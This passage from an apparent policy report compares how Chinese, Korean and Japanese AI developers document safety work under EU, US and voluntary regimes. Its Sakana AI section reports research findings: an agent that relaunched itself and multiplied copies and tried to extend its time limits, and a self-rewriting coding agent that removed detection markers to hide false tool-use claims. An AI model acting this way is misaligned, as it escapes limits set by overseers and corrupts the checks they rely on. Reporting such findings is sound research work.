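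It is also unclear what the Asian recipients had to answer. Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, describes the copyright requests to more than 30 companies as separate from the security requests. If so, an Asian developer may have had to explain only its training data. Andreas Mätzler, the founder of Prighter, gives a slightly different account in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and that those with systemic-risk models got additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

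Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office, and MiniMax names it as its representative. That MiniMax was one of the Asian recipients is therefore a reasonable guess, but unconfirmed. Mätzler's description of the requests is useful, despite a commercial interest in making them sound demanding. Mätzler says the Office's approach was "very cooperative" before August, but that it now expects companies to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared the documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or met the aims of its three chapters in another way.

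The summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance all entered the lab's list after 7 August. If the requests prompted them, the AI Office obtained more paperwork from Chinese developers in about three months than it had in a year when the duties carried no penalties. But Tencent also had a commercial reason to get its European documents in order, because it was launching Hy3 worldwide. One or two of the summaries may also have been online already, since the lab found summaries so hard to locate that it discovered some by accident.

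No comparable evidence exists for testing, because companies answer the Article 55 questions in confidence. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* notes that the AI Office has held technical dialogues with providers since 2025 and that most relevant providers have signed the Code. Outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office is holding such dialogues with the Chinese developers that haven't signed.

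The Office is also small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one person for each company that received a request, and many of those companies release several models a year. The unit can quickly notice a missing document, but specialists need weeks to judge whether a developer's biological-weapons evaluation was any good. It will presumably review OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before a Chinese company whose models are a few months behind.

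The Office is considering a more intrusive method. On 27 November it announced a January 2027 online workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators would work inside a company for long periods with access similar to its staff's. The topics include models that a company uses only internally, records of incidents, and advance notice of new training methods, according to ZDNet Korea. Such evaluators could find out what a safety framework changes in practice. But a Chinese developer would find it hard to let them in while its government is tightening control over AI technology leaving the country.

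### Whether California's or New York's law applies

Based on the available estimates, California's SB 53 binds none of the nineteen developers. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, about seven times the largest estimate in the table. Qwen3.8 would need about 175 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach it. California also counts later training, but if Alibaba pre-trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, later training would need more than four times as much computing as pre-training to reach the threshold.

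SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, a test that rules out different companies than the one for training scale. Samsung, NTT and SoftBank earn many times that amount but are very unlikely to have trained a model at anything near the scale the law covers. Z.ai has much larger ambitions in AI, but its 2025 revenue was only a little over $100 million. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are the most likely to meet both tests within a year or two.

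ByteDance is still the hardest developer to rule out as one covered by California's SB 53. It keeps the weights of its leading Seed models private, so outsiders cannot count the parameters, and it has the money and data centres for a very large training run. If it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the law requires it to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. A ByteDance framework that followed California's list of contents would be good evidence that the law had influenced a Chinese developer.

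New York's RAISE Act imposes no obligations until 1 January 2027. It is similar enough to California's law that largely the same developers should accept or avoid its obligations.

### American restrictions on Chinese developers

The American measures that affect Chinese developers are about national security, and they restrict what a company can buy or whom it can supply. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. The department added Zhipu (now Z.ai) in January 2025, saying that its research helped to modernise China's military. Several states, including Texas and New York, barred DeepSeek from government devices within weeks of R1's release.

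Under the newest restriction, suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced AI chips that go into data centres outside China if those centres provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting abroad the Nvidia chips they could not import. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

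None of these measures rewards safety work. Z.ai's listing depends on its alleged ties to the military, and good evaluation results would not get it removed. The device bans depend mainly on who controls the company and where users' data goes, and the chip rule depends on the customer's nationality. If Moonshot tested every model for biological-weapons risks and published all the results, it would still need the same licence as a Chinese company that tested nothing. The United States offers Chinese companies no equivalent of the European rules, under which a developer that does the safety work may sell to 450 million people.

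Congress does not seem to be moving towards one. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report, which found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It compares the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which spread because it was cheap and which the country later paid billions to remove. The recommendations include building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, and deterring illicit copying of American models. They are mostly meant to protect the United States from Chinese models, regardless of what the developers do to make them safer.

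Restrictions could reduce safety work. Dangerous-capability evaluations need computing power, and a laboratory short of chips may cut testing before it cuts training. A company excluded from American government contracts also has fewer customers likely to ask for test results. But slower releases would give developers more time to test each model, if they chose to use it that way.

American pressure might still help in two ways. The committee warns in its report that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and the American government has publicised particular weaknesses found in its tests. A developer that wants private customers abroad has a reason to fix publicised flaws, even if doing so does not change its legal position.

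European rules can also reach Chinese developers through their European customers. In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and according to Huxiu this pushed European companies towards Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Qwen into its industrial software. Such a customer needs documentation to meet its own obligations under European law, and it can change suppliers if Alibaba has none. By making American suppliers look unreliable, the US government may have given the EU more influence over Chinese developers than the US has gained through its own restrictions.

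## What Korean developers published before and after

None of the six Korean developers has signed the European codes, and none is known to have published an EU training-content summary. They have mostly published safety frameworks, ethics reports, test scores and other material that no foreign regulator asked for. The earliest of these publications followed promises the companies made in Seoul in May 2024, over a year before the AI Act's duties for model makers began.

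### What the companies promised in Seoul

Companies signed two documents around that month's AI summit. Naver and Samsung joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with fourteen foreign organisations including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu. "The World and Japan" Database (2024) lists six Korean signatories to the Seoul AI Business Pledge: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. KT, a telecoms company, is not one of the nineteen developers. Upstage signed neither document, so it made no promise in Seoul that anyone could check, though this is not evidence of how it tests its Solar models.

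The Business Pledge includes commitments that would be hard for a company to break, such as launching AI services that help socially vulnerable groups. It did give the signatories a domestic audience to report to. On 26 November 2024, all six told a science ministry conference about their risk management plans, research and internal governance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*.

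The Frontier commitments are much more specific. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would cross them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. Signatories could change their approach later, but had to explain the change publicly.

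These commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Naver and Samsung could reasonably argue that they have never built such a model, but both signed, and every signatory promised to publish a framework.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which companies kept their commitment to publish a safety framework. As of December 2025, it counted Naver's framework among twelve published company policies and mentioned Samsung's separately as an "on-device" framework.

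### Naver's two frameworks

Naver met the deadline almost eight months early. It launched a beta version of its framework on 17 June 2024, as Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* reported, and an English text followed on 7 August. Naver (2024) named two risks, loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse as people using AI to develop biochemical weapons or in other ways contrary to its original purpose.

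Naver sorted AI systems into three tiers to address the risk of loss of control. Frontier systems were those with the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years. Naver would evaluate them every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It set no evaluation schedule for "hyperscale" systems, the tier below, and would decide on one for future systems once their capabilities became clearer.

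The schedule is imprecise. Naver did not state which tier its own HyperCLOVA X models were in, and if they were only hyperscale, the quarterly evaluations applied to none of them. It also didn't define performance, and a model that answers 60% of test questions correctly cannot improve its score sixfold. Naver suggested that the amount of computing could indicate capability, so the trigger may in practice have meant six times the compute.

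For misuse, Naver's decision on releasing a system depended on whether it had a special purpose, such as work with biochemical substances, and how much it needed safety guardrails. If the need was low, Naver would release a general-purpose system and monitor it, but offer a special-purpose one only to authorised users. If the need was high, Naver would release a general-purpose system only after adding safeguards, and would not deploy a special-purpose one.

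Naver (2026) published version 2.0 on 7 July 2026, less than six months after Korea's AI Basic Act took effect. It builds on the misuse half of the beta. It names three groups to protect (users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three aims (protecting life and physical safety, protecting economic value and preventing unjust discrimination). Pairing each group with each aim gives nine kinds of risk. Loss of control is not one of them, and the text no longer mentions biochemical weapons.

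Naver now classifies services instead of models. Its highest category covers services in the fields that the AI Basic Act calls high-impact, if they could greatly affect people. Naver assesses the impact of these services before launch and continues safety evaluations afterwards. The evaluations check whether a service works as intended and whether its output is harmful or inaccurate, but Naver doesn't say how often they take place. The other categories require safety measures suited to the service, and for low-impact services with a narrow use, Naver mostly deals with problems after launch. No category leads to a refusal to deploy anymore, although one did in 2024.

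The organisation behind the framework has become stronger, however. In March 2026 Naver set up an AI Safety Center under its chief corporate responsibility officer, with staff who work on safety across the company. Oversight has three layers. The teams that build and run services apply the framework, the centre and a risk management working group form the middle layer, and the board's risk management committee makes the final decisions, as it did under the beta. The main addition is the dedicated centre. Its nearest equivalent in the beta, the Future AI Center, brought teams together to discuss risks.

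The table applies the five signs of a real change to both versions.

| Sign | Beta (2024) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision changed by a test | A rule against deploying the riskiest systems, but no example | Services have to meet Naver's safety standards, but no example |
| Change to the model | Safety updates to HyperCLOVA X, using Korean bias and safety datasets | Safety measures for each service, no specific model change |
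| Repeated testing | Every three months or at a sixfold rise, for frontier systems; no results | Continuing evaluations without a set interval; no results |
| People who can stop a release | Board committee | Board committee, supported by a dedicated safety centre |
| Outside checks | A public red-teaming event in April 2024; some datasets open to all | Advice from outside experts, work with Korea's AI Safety Institute, regular progress reports |

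Only the fourth row clearly improved. Naver gives three reasons for the new approach: AI is now part of many of its services, those services combine its own models with other companies', and policy has changed. These are good reasons to start reviewing services, but they don't explain why Naver stopped covering loss of control, and under the Seoul commitments it owed the public an explanation. The omission is odd because Naver is introducing AI agents, and it acknowledges in the same document that agents reason and act autonomously within limits that users set.

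Version 2.0 mentions "global developments" but no EU law. If Naver had written it for the AI Office, loss of control would have been one of the last things to cut, because the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it. Naver took its top risk category from the Korean Act, whose severe-risk duties probably don't reach any Naver model. Domestic law may therefore have drawn the company's attention away from severe risks and towards sensitive uses such as hiring and lending. (Losing its place in the national model project can't have encouraged Naver to plan for frontier models either.)

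### Samsung's framework and its American disclosure

Samsung announced its framework at the Paris summit in February 2025, so it too met the deadline. The five-page *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Evaluators choose public benchmarks for problems such as toxicity, bias and untruthfulness, and compare the model with reference models. A red team then attacks the model in an isolated environment. When the testers find a weakness, the developers consider retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the testers plan another assessment.

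This process could well change models, but Samsung gives no results and no example of a model that it retrained or rejected. It also sets no threshold for an intolerable risk and doesn't discuss weapons or loss of control, although its *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, lists "dangerous information" among the risks it tests for. The page presents the framework as part of fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge and doesn't mention the Frontier commitments, under which Samsung had promised a framework on severe risks. Samsung published its framework on time, but the framework doesn't fulfill that promise.

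A model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be much help to someone designing a pathogen, so a short framework might be proportionate for such models. Samsung did not make this argument in the document, although the commitments ask companies to explain their thresholds.

Samsung names no foreign law in the framework and promises only to update its processes in response to "applicable laws and regulations". But an American law probably led it to publish another document. On 1 January 2026, Samsung (2026) published a summary of the training data for its generative AI under twelve headings, including the number of data points, whether the data contain personal information and when Samsung first used them. The date and the headings match California's AB 2013, a law on training-data disclosure that is separate from SB 53 and took effect that day. Samsung doesn't mention the law, so the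 connection is an inference, but it is hard to think of another reason to choose those twelve headings.

Samsung's disclosure is a compliance document. Samsung describes its sources as a mix of public, licensed and synthetic data but names no dataset. It gives the total as roughly one trillion data points without defining a data point.

That figure might also help explain why Samsung has no known EU summary. If a data point is a token, a model trained once on the whole collection would need about 17 billion parameters to reach 10^23 operations, the EU's usual threshold for a general-purpose model. Models that run on phones are normally much smaller, so those in the phones Samsung sells in Europe may be too small for the AI Act's model rules to apply.

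### LG AI Research's reports and K-EXAONE

LG AI Research is the only one of the six that names the EU AI Act as a reason for an internal safety process. In its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025*, published on 19 February 2026, the company writes that it introduced its "AI Ethical Impact Assessment" in 2024 in response to growing regulatory expectations, and gives the AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act as examples. Project teams identify risks, choose remedies, assign someone to each and check at the end whether they carried them out. The assessment is mandatory, and a project cannot move to its next stage until the team has completed it.

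LG has published figures for 2024 and 2025 that allow a rough comparison before and after the AI Act's model duties began in August 2025, and they changed little between the two years. Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'* reports that LG's teams identified 229 risks in 70 projects in 2024, or about 3.3 per project. In 2025 they found 219 in roughly 60 projects, or about 3.7 per project. The share of remedies they carried out rose from 81% to 82%.

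The assessment also differs from Article 55 in what it covers. In 2025, 60% of the risks concerned data, such as unrepresentative samples or uncertain copyright. Other common risks were unclear responsibilities and open-source licences. LG plans to reorganise the process around levels of risk from 2026, again citing both laws, so European law may come to influence it more.

LG's model testing is more relevant to severe risks. In 2025 the company set up an AI Safety Task Force and drew up a list of 226 risk categories. Sixty concern sensitive Korean subjects such as relations with North Korea, and 36 cover future risks, including loss of control. Internal and external red teams attacked the models in six languages, including German and Spanish. LG then used the weaknesses they found to train EXAONE to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Because LG releases the weights of its main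 models, that training reaches users in every country. This change to the model is better documented than anything Naver or Samsung has published.

The scores deserve more caution because LG wrote the benchmark itself, with ten items for each of the 226 categories, or 2,260 in total. K-EXAONE, a model with 236 billion parameters that LG released in January 2026, scored 96.1%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 73.0% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 66.2%. LG based its red teaming, safety training and benchmark on the same list of risks, so K-EXAONE's safety training covered the risks it was tested on, while the other models were not trained from that list. Ten questions about losing human control can show how a model talks about the subject, but not whether an agent built on it would resist being switched off.

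European law didn't require any of this testing. If K-EXAONE uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, it would need about 70 trillion training tokens to reach the Act's higher threshold of 10^25 operations. It would pass the lower threshold of 10^23 after 0.7 trillion, so it is almost certainly a general-purpose model under the Act. If LG is offering it in Europe, LG must publish a training-content summary now, because the model is too new for the extended deadline.

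LG is unusually well prepared to write a summary of its training data. Its lawyers use an AI agent, EXAONE Nexus, that traces where training data came from. The agent checked 2,852 datasets whose licences appeared to allow commercial use and found that only 605 were usable for commercial AI training. LG has therefore done more work on data than the summary requires, apparently to avoid copyright lawsuits, but is not known to have published a summary.

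### Kakao, SK Telecom and KT

Kakao presented its first safety document, the Kakao AI Safety Initiative, to a domestic audience at its own developer event in October 2024, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* (2024). Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* describes a repeating cycle of identifying, assessing and responding to risks. It classes risks as technical or ethical depending on whether an AI or a person causes them. A safety team, a company-wide risk committee and the company's top decision-makers review them in turn. Kakao does not name a particular law, set thresholds or commit to a testing schedule.

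Kakao's later releases are more concrete. On 27 May 2025, it published three safety filters, called Kanana Safeguard, that anyone can use and modify (Kakao, 2025). One detects harmful content such as hate speech, another flags requests that raise legal problems, and the third detects attempts to manipulate an AI system. Other Korean developers can add the filters to their own products, but the filters work only in products that include them.

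Kakao published its first comparative safety scores on 18 August 2026, for two small open models with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters. The test, AssurAI, has 9,560 items in 35 risk categories. Kakao developed it with KAIST, a Korean university, and a telecoms industry association as part of a science ministry project. Another AI model graded the responses. Both Kakao models scored 0.70, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. Google's comparable Gemma models scored 0.68 and 0.66, and Alibaba's Qwen models 0.58 and 0.62.

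Kakao's lead over Google is small, and once again the top scorer had helped write the test. Kakao released the models on 28 July, three weeks before it announced the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release. The company plans to assess safety before every public release and to extend the assessments to agents. If it publishes comparable scores for its next few models, it will be doing the repeated testing that Naver promised in 2024. The 3-billion-parameter model would need about 5.6 trillion training tokens just to reach the EU's lower threshold, so the AI Act's testing duties can't be why Kakao tested it.

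On 3 March 2026, SK Telecom entered its model A.X K1 in a red-teaming event at the Mobile World Congress trade show in Barcelona. European law played no part in this. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, ran the event with Selectstar, an AI evaluation company. About 100 evaluators looked for problems such as discriminatory answers and information leaks, according to Digital Today's *SKT to verify reliability of national AI model at MWC* (2026). An outside test is a better sign of safety practice than an internal one, but a one-day event at a trade show is also good publicity.

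SK Telecom announced that A.X K1 also scored 9.2 out of 10 on a Korean state benchmark, tying with LG for first among the five teams in the national model project. The score combines safety with mathematics, knowledge and other abilities, so a model could score well without being especially safe. Despite its 519 billion total parameters, A.X K1 is probably below the EU's threshold for safety testing, 10^25 training operations. SK Telecom compares it with DeepSeek-V3.1 as a model of similar active size. With V3's 37 billion active parameters, it would need about 45 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, three times what DeepSeek used for V3.

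KT, whose customers are mostly in Korea, lists the EU AI Act as a global standard in its *Responsible AI Technical Report* (September 2025), alongside an American government framework and Microsoft's internal rules. The report's eleven risk categories include weaponisation, which covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several evaluators score each answer from 0 to 3, and only 0 counts as safe. KT repeats the evaluation if the evaluators disagree too much, and separately checks whether the model refuses harmless requests.

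KT cites European law and tests how its models handle questions about weapons, although it doesn't depend on European sales. It studied the AI Act and OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks and adapted them to Korean conditions. Foreign rules can evidently spread as reference material, which burdens everyone less than market pressure does. A citation of the AI Act in a Korean document is therefore poor evidence that access to the European market changed anything.

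### Whether European sales changed any testing

Korean specialists mostly expect the AI Act to create paperwork for exporters. The law professor Choi Kyung-jin predicted little immediate effect. The August 2026 article by 이 and 남 reports that firms had been building their own compliance systems under the AI Basic Act since January, so they had little reason to change policy again for a European deadline. Park Jung-ho, the executive who expected a heavier burden on exporters, also thought the rules could make Korean AI more trusted and competitive abroad.

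After the EU postponed its high-risk rules, the law firm Hwawoo warned companies not to relax, arguing that only the deadline had changed. It advised them to use the extra time to sort out their risk classification, documentation and governance. This is sensible legal advice, but none of those tasks involves testing a model.

An EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 is more likely to affect what models produce. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A Korean company that sells an image generator in Europe has a strong reason to test for both, but the ban is only days old.

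None of the Korean companies' documents describes a safety test that a developer added or changed because it sells in Europe. The nearest case is LG Electronics, a sister company of LG AI Research that sells appliances there. In the accountability report, LG Electronics describes mandatory development checklists that vary by jurisdiction. Staff first classify a product as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk, the levels commonly used to describe the AI Act. They then decide whether the company is acting as a provider, deployer, distributor or importer, all terms from the Act. They also review matters such as data protection, quality and the assessment of the AI model.

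European law has therefore become part of how LG Electronics develops products, and a checklist that includes a model assessment could lead to more testing. But the company publishes neither the checklists nor any test results, and it has not reported changing or withholding any product because of the checklists. The only improvement it has measured is faster legal review of marketing claims about AI, which now takes three days instead of about two weeks.

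## What Japanese developers published before and after

Much of what outsiders know about safety work at Japanese AI companies comes from one voluntary questionnaire. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Most of the Japanese answers discussed here are from April 2025. The EU had already passed the AI Act, but its duties for model makers would not take effect for more than three months.

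### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct that recommends eleven actions to developers of advanced AI. In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD launched a standard questionnaire on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

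The questionnaire's seven sections cover how a company identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes, who is responsible, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it funds and how its AI benefits society. One question is about how the company tests whether a model or system is ready to leave development. The first version doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, so a company could answer every question without discussing either.

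Companies must answer all the questions, attest that the answers are accurate and file again every year. The OECD checks that the company is based in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work. It does not assess whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though it can delist a company that gave false information or went more than a year without filing. Participation is broad enough that the OECD's *Browse Reports* page lists a Korean preparatory school.

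By launch day, seven Japanese companies had pledged to take part, according to *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025). Five are among the nineteen developers compared here: NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, SoftBank and Preferred Networks. The others were KDDI, a telecoms company that owns the model developer ELYZA, and Rakuten, an online retailer that also trains language models. All seven filed in April 2025, and the industrial group Hitachi and the AI company ABEJA followed in November. The University of Tokyo (2026) noted that Japan had more participating companies than any other country.

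On 2 October 2026 the OECD published new reports from NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, KDDI, Rakuten and Hitachi. SoftBank and Preferred Networks had not filed again by the end of November, seven months after their yearly reports were due.

### What the companies wrote in 2025

SoftBank gave one of the strongest answers on release decisions. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), it wrote that it puts commercial services through quality checks, and that if they fall short, "we decide not to release them". It also uses red-teaming results in the model's later training. ABEJA wrote in its report of the same title that it releases only systems that pass its tests, and may retrain a model that does badly. Neither company gave an example of something it had held back.

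Preferred Networks gave a much weaker answer to the same question: "We are considering implementing red team testing for our LLM products." Elsewhere in its report, it wrote that it already ran such tests on products "as necessary". These answers are hard to reconcile, but the OECD's checks would not have caught this because neither answer was blank.

KDDI answered the question about testing by describing a checklist and interviews by internal auditors during the planning phase, when there may not yet be a system to test. A report with little detail can understate what a company does on safety. Rakuten wrote "N/A" when asked about its safety research and investment, but in the same report it described a department for AI safety and security and said it had assessed the risks of 48 uses of AI in three months. In *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*, Saito and Hirate (2025) told a government panel in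 October that Rakuten was tuning filters against malicious prompts and building a monitoring system.

Several companies bring in outsiders, though usually for narrow purposes. NTT seeks third-party red-teaming for language models intended for public use, while its own staff check systems built for particular organisations. NTT designed its tsuzumi model for business clients, so the model may seldom undergo third-party red-teaming. NEC has outside specialists assess the security of its generative AI. Fujitsu worked with Ben-Gurion University in Israel to develop the automated scanner it uses, which checks for more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities.

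Most of this work is about security flaws, bias, privacy and offensive output. NEC, for example, rates vulnerabilities with CVSS, a standard score for software flaws. CVSS helps developers decide which bug to fix first, but it can't measure whether a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen.

None of the seven original participants discussed weapons or loss of control in its answers on risk assessment and testing. KDDI came closest, writing that ELYZA removes harmful content from its data by hand, following a list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. That list includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

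### Principles, model documents and test results

Japanese companies were publishing AI principles well before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Fujitsu issued its AI Commitment in March 2019, and NEC issued its AI and Human Rights Principles a month later. Both were general statements of values. The 2025 reports are more useful because they describe committees, review meetings and tests, but important details are still private. For example, NEC wrote that its governance rules are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what result would stop a product from shipping.

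| Developer | Safety testing described in 2025 | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Red-teaming and fixed sets of adversarial questions | The public, for some evaluations |
| NTT | Outside red-teaming for models the public uses | Customers, for systems built around a model |
| Fujitsu | Automated vulnerability scans and fairness checks | Customers, depending on the contract |
| NEC | Outside security assessments and bias checks before shipment | Customers |
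| Preferred Networks | Red-teaming under consideration, bias tests planned | Customers whose contracts require it |

SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions, which trains the Sarashina models, has published the most about how testing changes a model. More than 20 people were attacking Sarashina every day in July 2025, according to slides from SB Intuitions (2025). When an attack works, the team writes a better answer and adds it to the training data. One tester got Sarashina to give out a nursery school's address, and the corrected answer is a refusal. The company plotted the model's safety score over time against two older OpenAI models and called the progress "quite good".

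A team that size costs money every month, and its work changes the model itself, so this is the clearest evidence of alignment investment at a Japanese developer. Wataoka (2025), in *LLM開発段階における安全性‧セキュリティ対策*, told a ministry panel that SB Intuitions also has a Responsible AI team, which has published research on jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. But the company scored its own model, and leaking an address is a much less serious failure than those Article 55 of the AI Act is meant to prevent.

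The documents for PLaMo and tsuzumi serve other purposes. Preferred Networks cited a blog post and research papers on its PLaMo 100B model as disclosures about training data, while keeping test results private by default. NTT (2026) promoted the May 2026 update of tsuzumi 2 for how well it handles charts and tables in Japanese business documents on a single GPU. NTT's 2025 answers are mostly about systems that let a model search a client's documents. NTT wrote that it did no further training on the models in these systems, so the answers reveal little about how it made tsuzumi.

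Preferred Networks has more safety governance than its weak answer suggests. According to the company's slides (Preferred Networks, 2025), its chief executive chairs the committee that oversees AI risk, and its quality guidelines cover the misuse of specialist knowledge and the use of its products for crime. The slides are about governance and include no tests on dangerous biology, though a rule against misusing specialist knowledge could easily lead to them.

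### Preparations for the AI Act

The AI Act influenced Japanese companies' internal rules before its duties for model makers applied. NTT wrote in April 2025 that it based its risk definitions on the Act and Japanese government guidelines, and that it kept revising its policy to match them. It sorts AI projects into prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk categories. SoftBank has four risk levels, based on the Act's categories, a list of sensitive Japanese industries, the number of users and expected revenue.

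NTT sells IT services across Europe, but SoftBank's telecoms business is overwhelmingly Japanese, so the prospect of European sales probably doesn't explain why SoftBank used the same source. AIST (2025), a national research institute, interviewed 28 Japanese companies that were advanced users of generative AI. The successful ones also typically drew on the AI Act when writing internal rules, along with Japanese and foreign guidelines and the laws of their industry. These rules often had a general policy at the top and checklists underneath. In Korea, KT likewise used the Act as reference material.

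These companies mostly borrowed the Act's method of sorting uses of AI by risk. That method can change how NTT reviews a hiring tool, but it gives no reason to test tsuzumi for dangerous capabilities.

Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi all have large businesses in Europe, and much of their preparation has been work on technical standards. Fujitsu had three people on the European committee that drafts AI standards to support the Act. It also supplied five of its tools to AKOS, an Italian start-up whose platform helps other businesses comply, so the Act is partly a sales opportunity for Fujitsu. NEC takes part in international and regional standards bodies. Hitachi appointed three experts to the international committee on AI standards, and a specialised committee assesses its high-risk projects before they go ahead.

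Fujitsu and Hitachi contributed to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and ABEJA uses it as a reference. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard, but helping to write the standard isn't evidence that a company has been certified. A certificate is a decent sign that someone is responsible for AI risks and reviews them regularly. However, the auditor examines the management system and doesn't test whether a model will help with a cyberattack.

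These three companies' preparation mostly concerns products and services. Hitachi is the clearest case, because it told the OECD that it neither develops nor provides its own large language models. Fujitsu offers one, Takane, but its partner Cohere, which filed its own OECD report in October 2026, probably does much of the testing of the underlying model. In their 2025 answers on risk and testing, none of the three described retraining or withholding a model because of European law.

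### Sakana AI's research papers

Sakana AI has little business in Europe and never answered the OECD questionnaire. But it has published research papers with findings more relevant to loss of control than anything in the seven companies' answers on risk and testing.

*The AI Scientist* (2024), by Chris Lu and colleagues, describes a system that thinks of research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. In one run, the system edited its code to launch itself again, and copies of the program multiplied until a person stepped in. When experiments hit a time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. The researchers recommended running such systems in a sealed-off environment with restricted internet access.

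*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) then described a coding agent, built by Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, that rewrites itself. The researchers asked it to stop claiming it had used tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these false claims.

No foreign law required Sakana AI to report any of this. Researchers gain credit for surprising results, including embarrassing ones, and that incentive seems to have produced more candour about autonomous systems than either the AI Act or the OECD. But a paper doesn't commit Sakana AI to anything, and a customer can't learn from it what result would lead the company to delay a product or who could make that decision.

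### Voluntary reporting compared with European law

The Hiroshima questionnaire has produced more public information about safety at Japanese companies than the AI Act has. Nine companies described their procedures in their 2025 answers, while no Japanese developer is known to have published an EU training-content summary.

The companies may also benefit internally. In the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2025), NTT wrote that taking part in the Hiroshima process had earned it recognition as a leader in managing AI risk and strengthened support within the group for its worldwide policies. This could be very useful to a risk office that has to persuade many subsidiaries.

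It is much less clear that the questionnaire improved safety practice. The handbook describes seven phases of AI governance and advises companies to reach the fourth or fifth before they report, so a report should mostly describe things the company already does. Preferred Networks was able to file while it was still considering red-teaming. The University of Tokyo's *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), which draws on interviews with twelve participating organisations, recommends making the reports easier to compare. That would help, because a company feels little pressure from another company's better answer if readers can't compare the two.

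The questionnaire was also partly domestic. Japan's government had started the Hiroshima process, and a ministry published the names of the seven companies that agreed to take part. Preferred Networks receives state support for training compute and sits on several government committees, so it had good reasons to take part. The high Japanese turnout therefore supports the case for voluntary reporting no more strongly than it supports the view that home governments matter most.

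Voluntary reporting could still lead to stronger obligations. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes's (2026) prediction of "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become market expectations that work like regulation. Six Japanese companies filed again in 2026, which is consistent with that prediction, but SoftBank's absence is a reason for caution. Its report was one of the best of the first round, and it apparently saw no urgent need to write another.

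### The objection that Japanese models are too small

Defenders of the Japanese companies can reply that severe-risk tests would waste money on models this small, and for today's models and for weapons, they are mostly right. Tsuzumi 2 has 30 billion parameters, according to the investor site Alpha Spread. Preferred Networks trained PLaMo 100B on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Someone who wants help with a weapon has little reason to use either model when much stronger ones are free to download.

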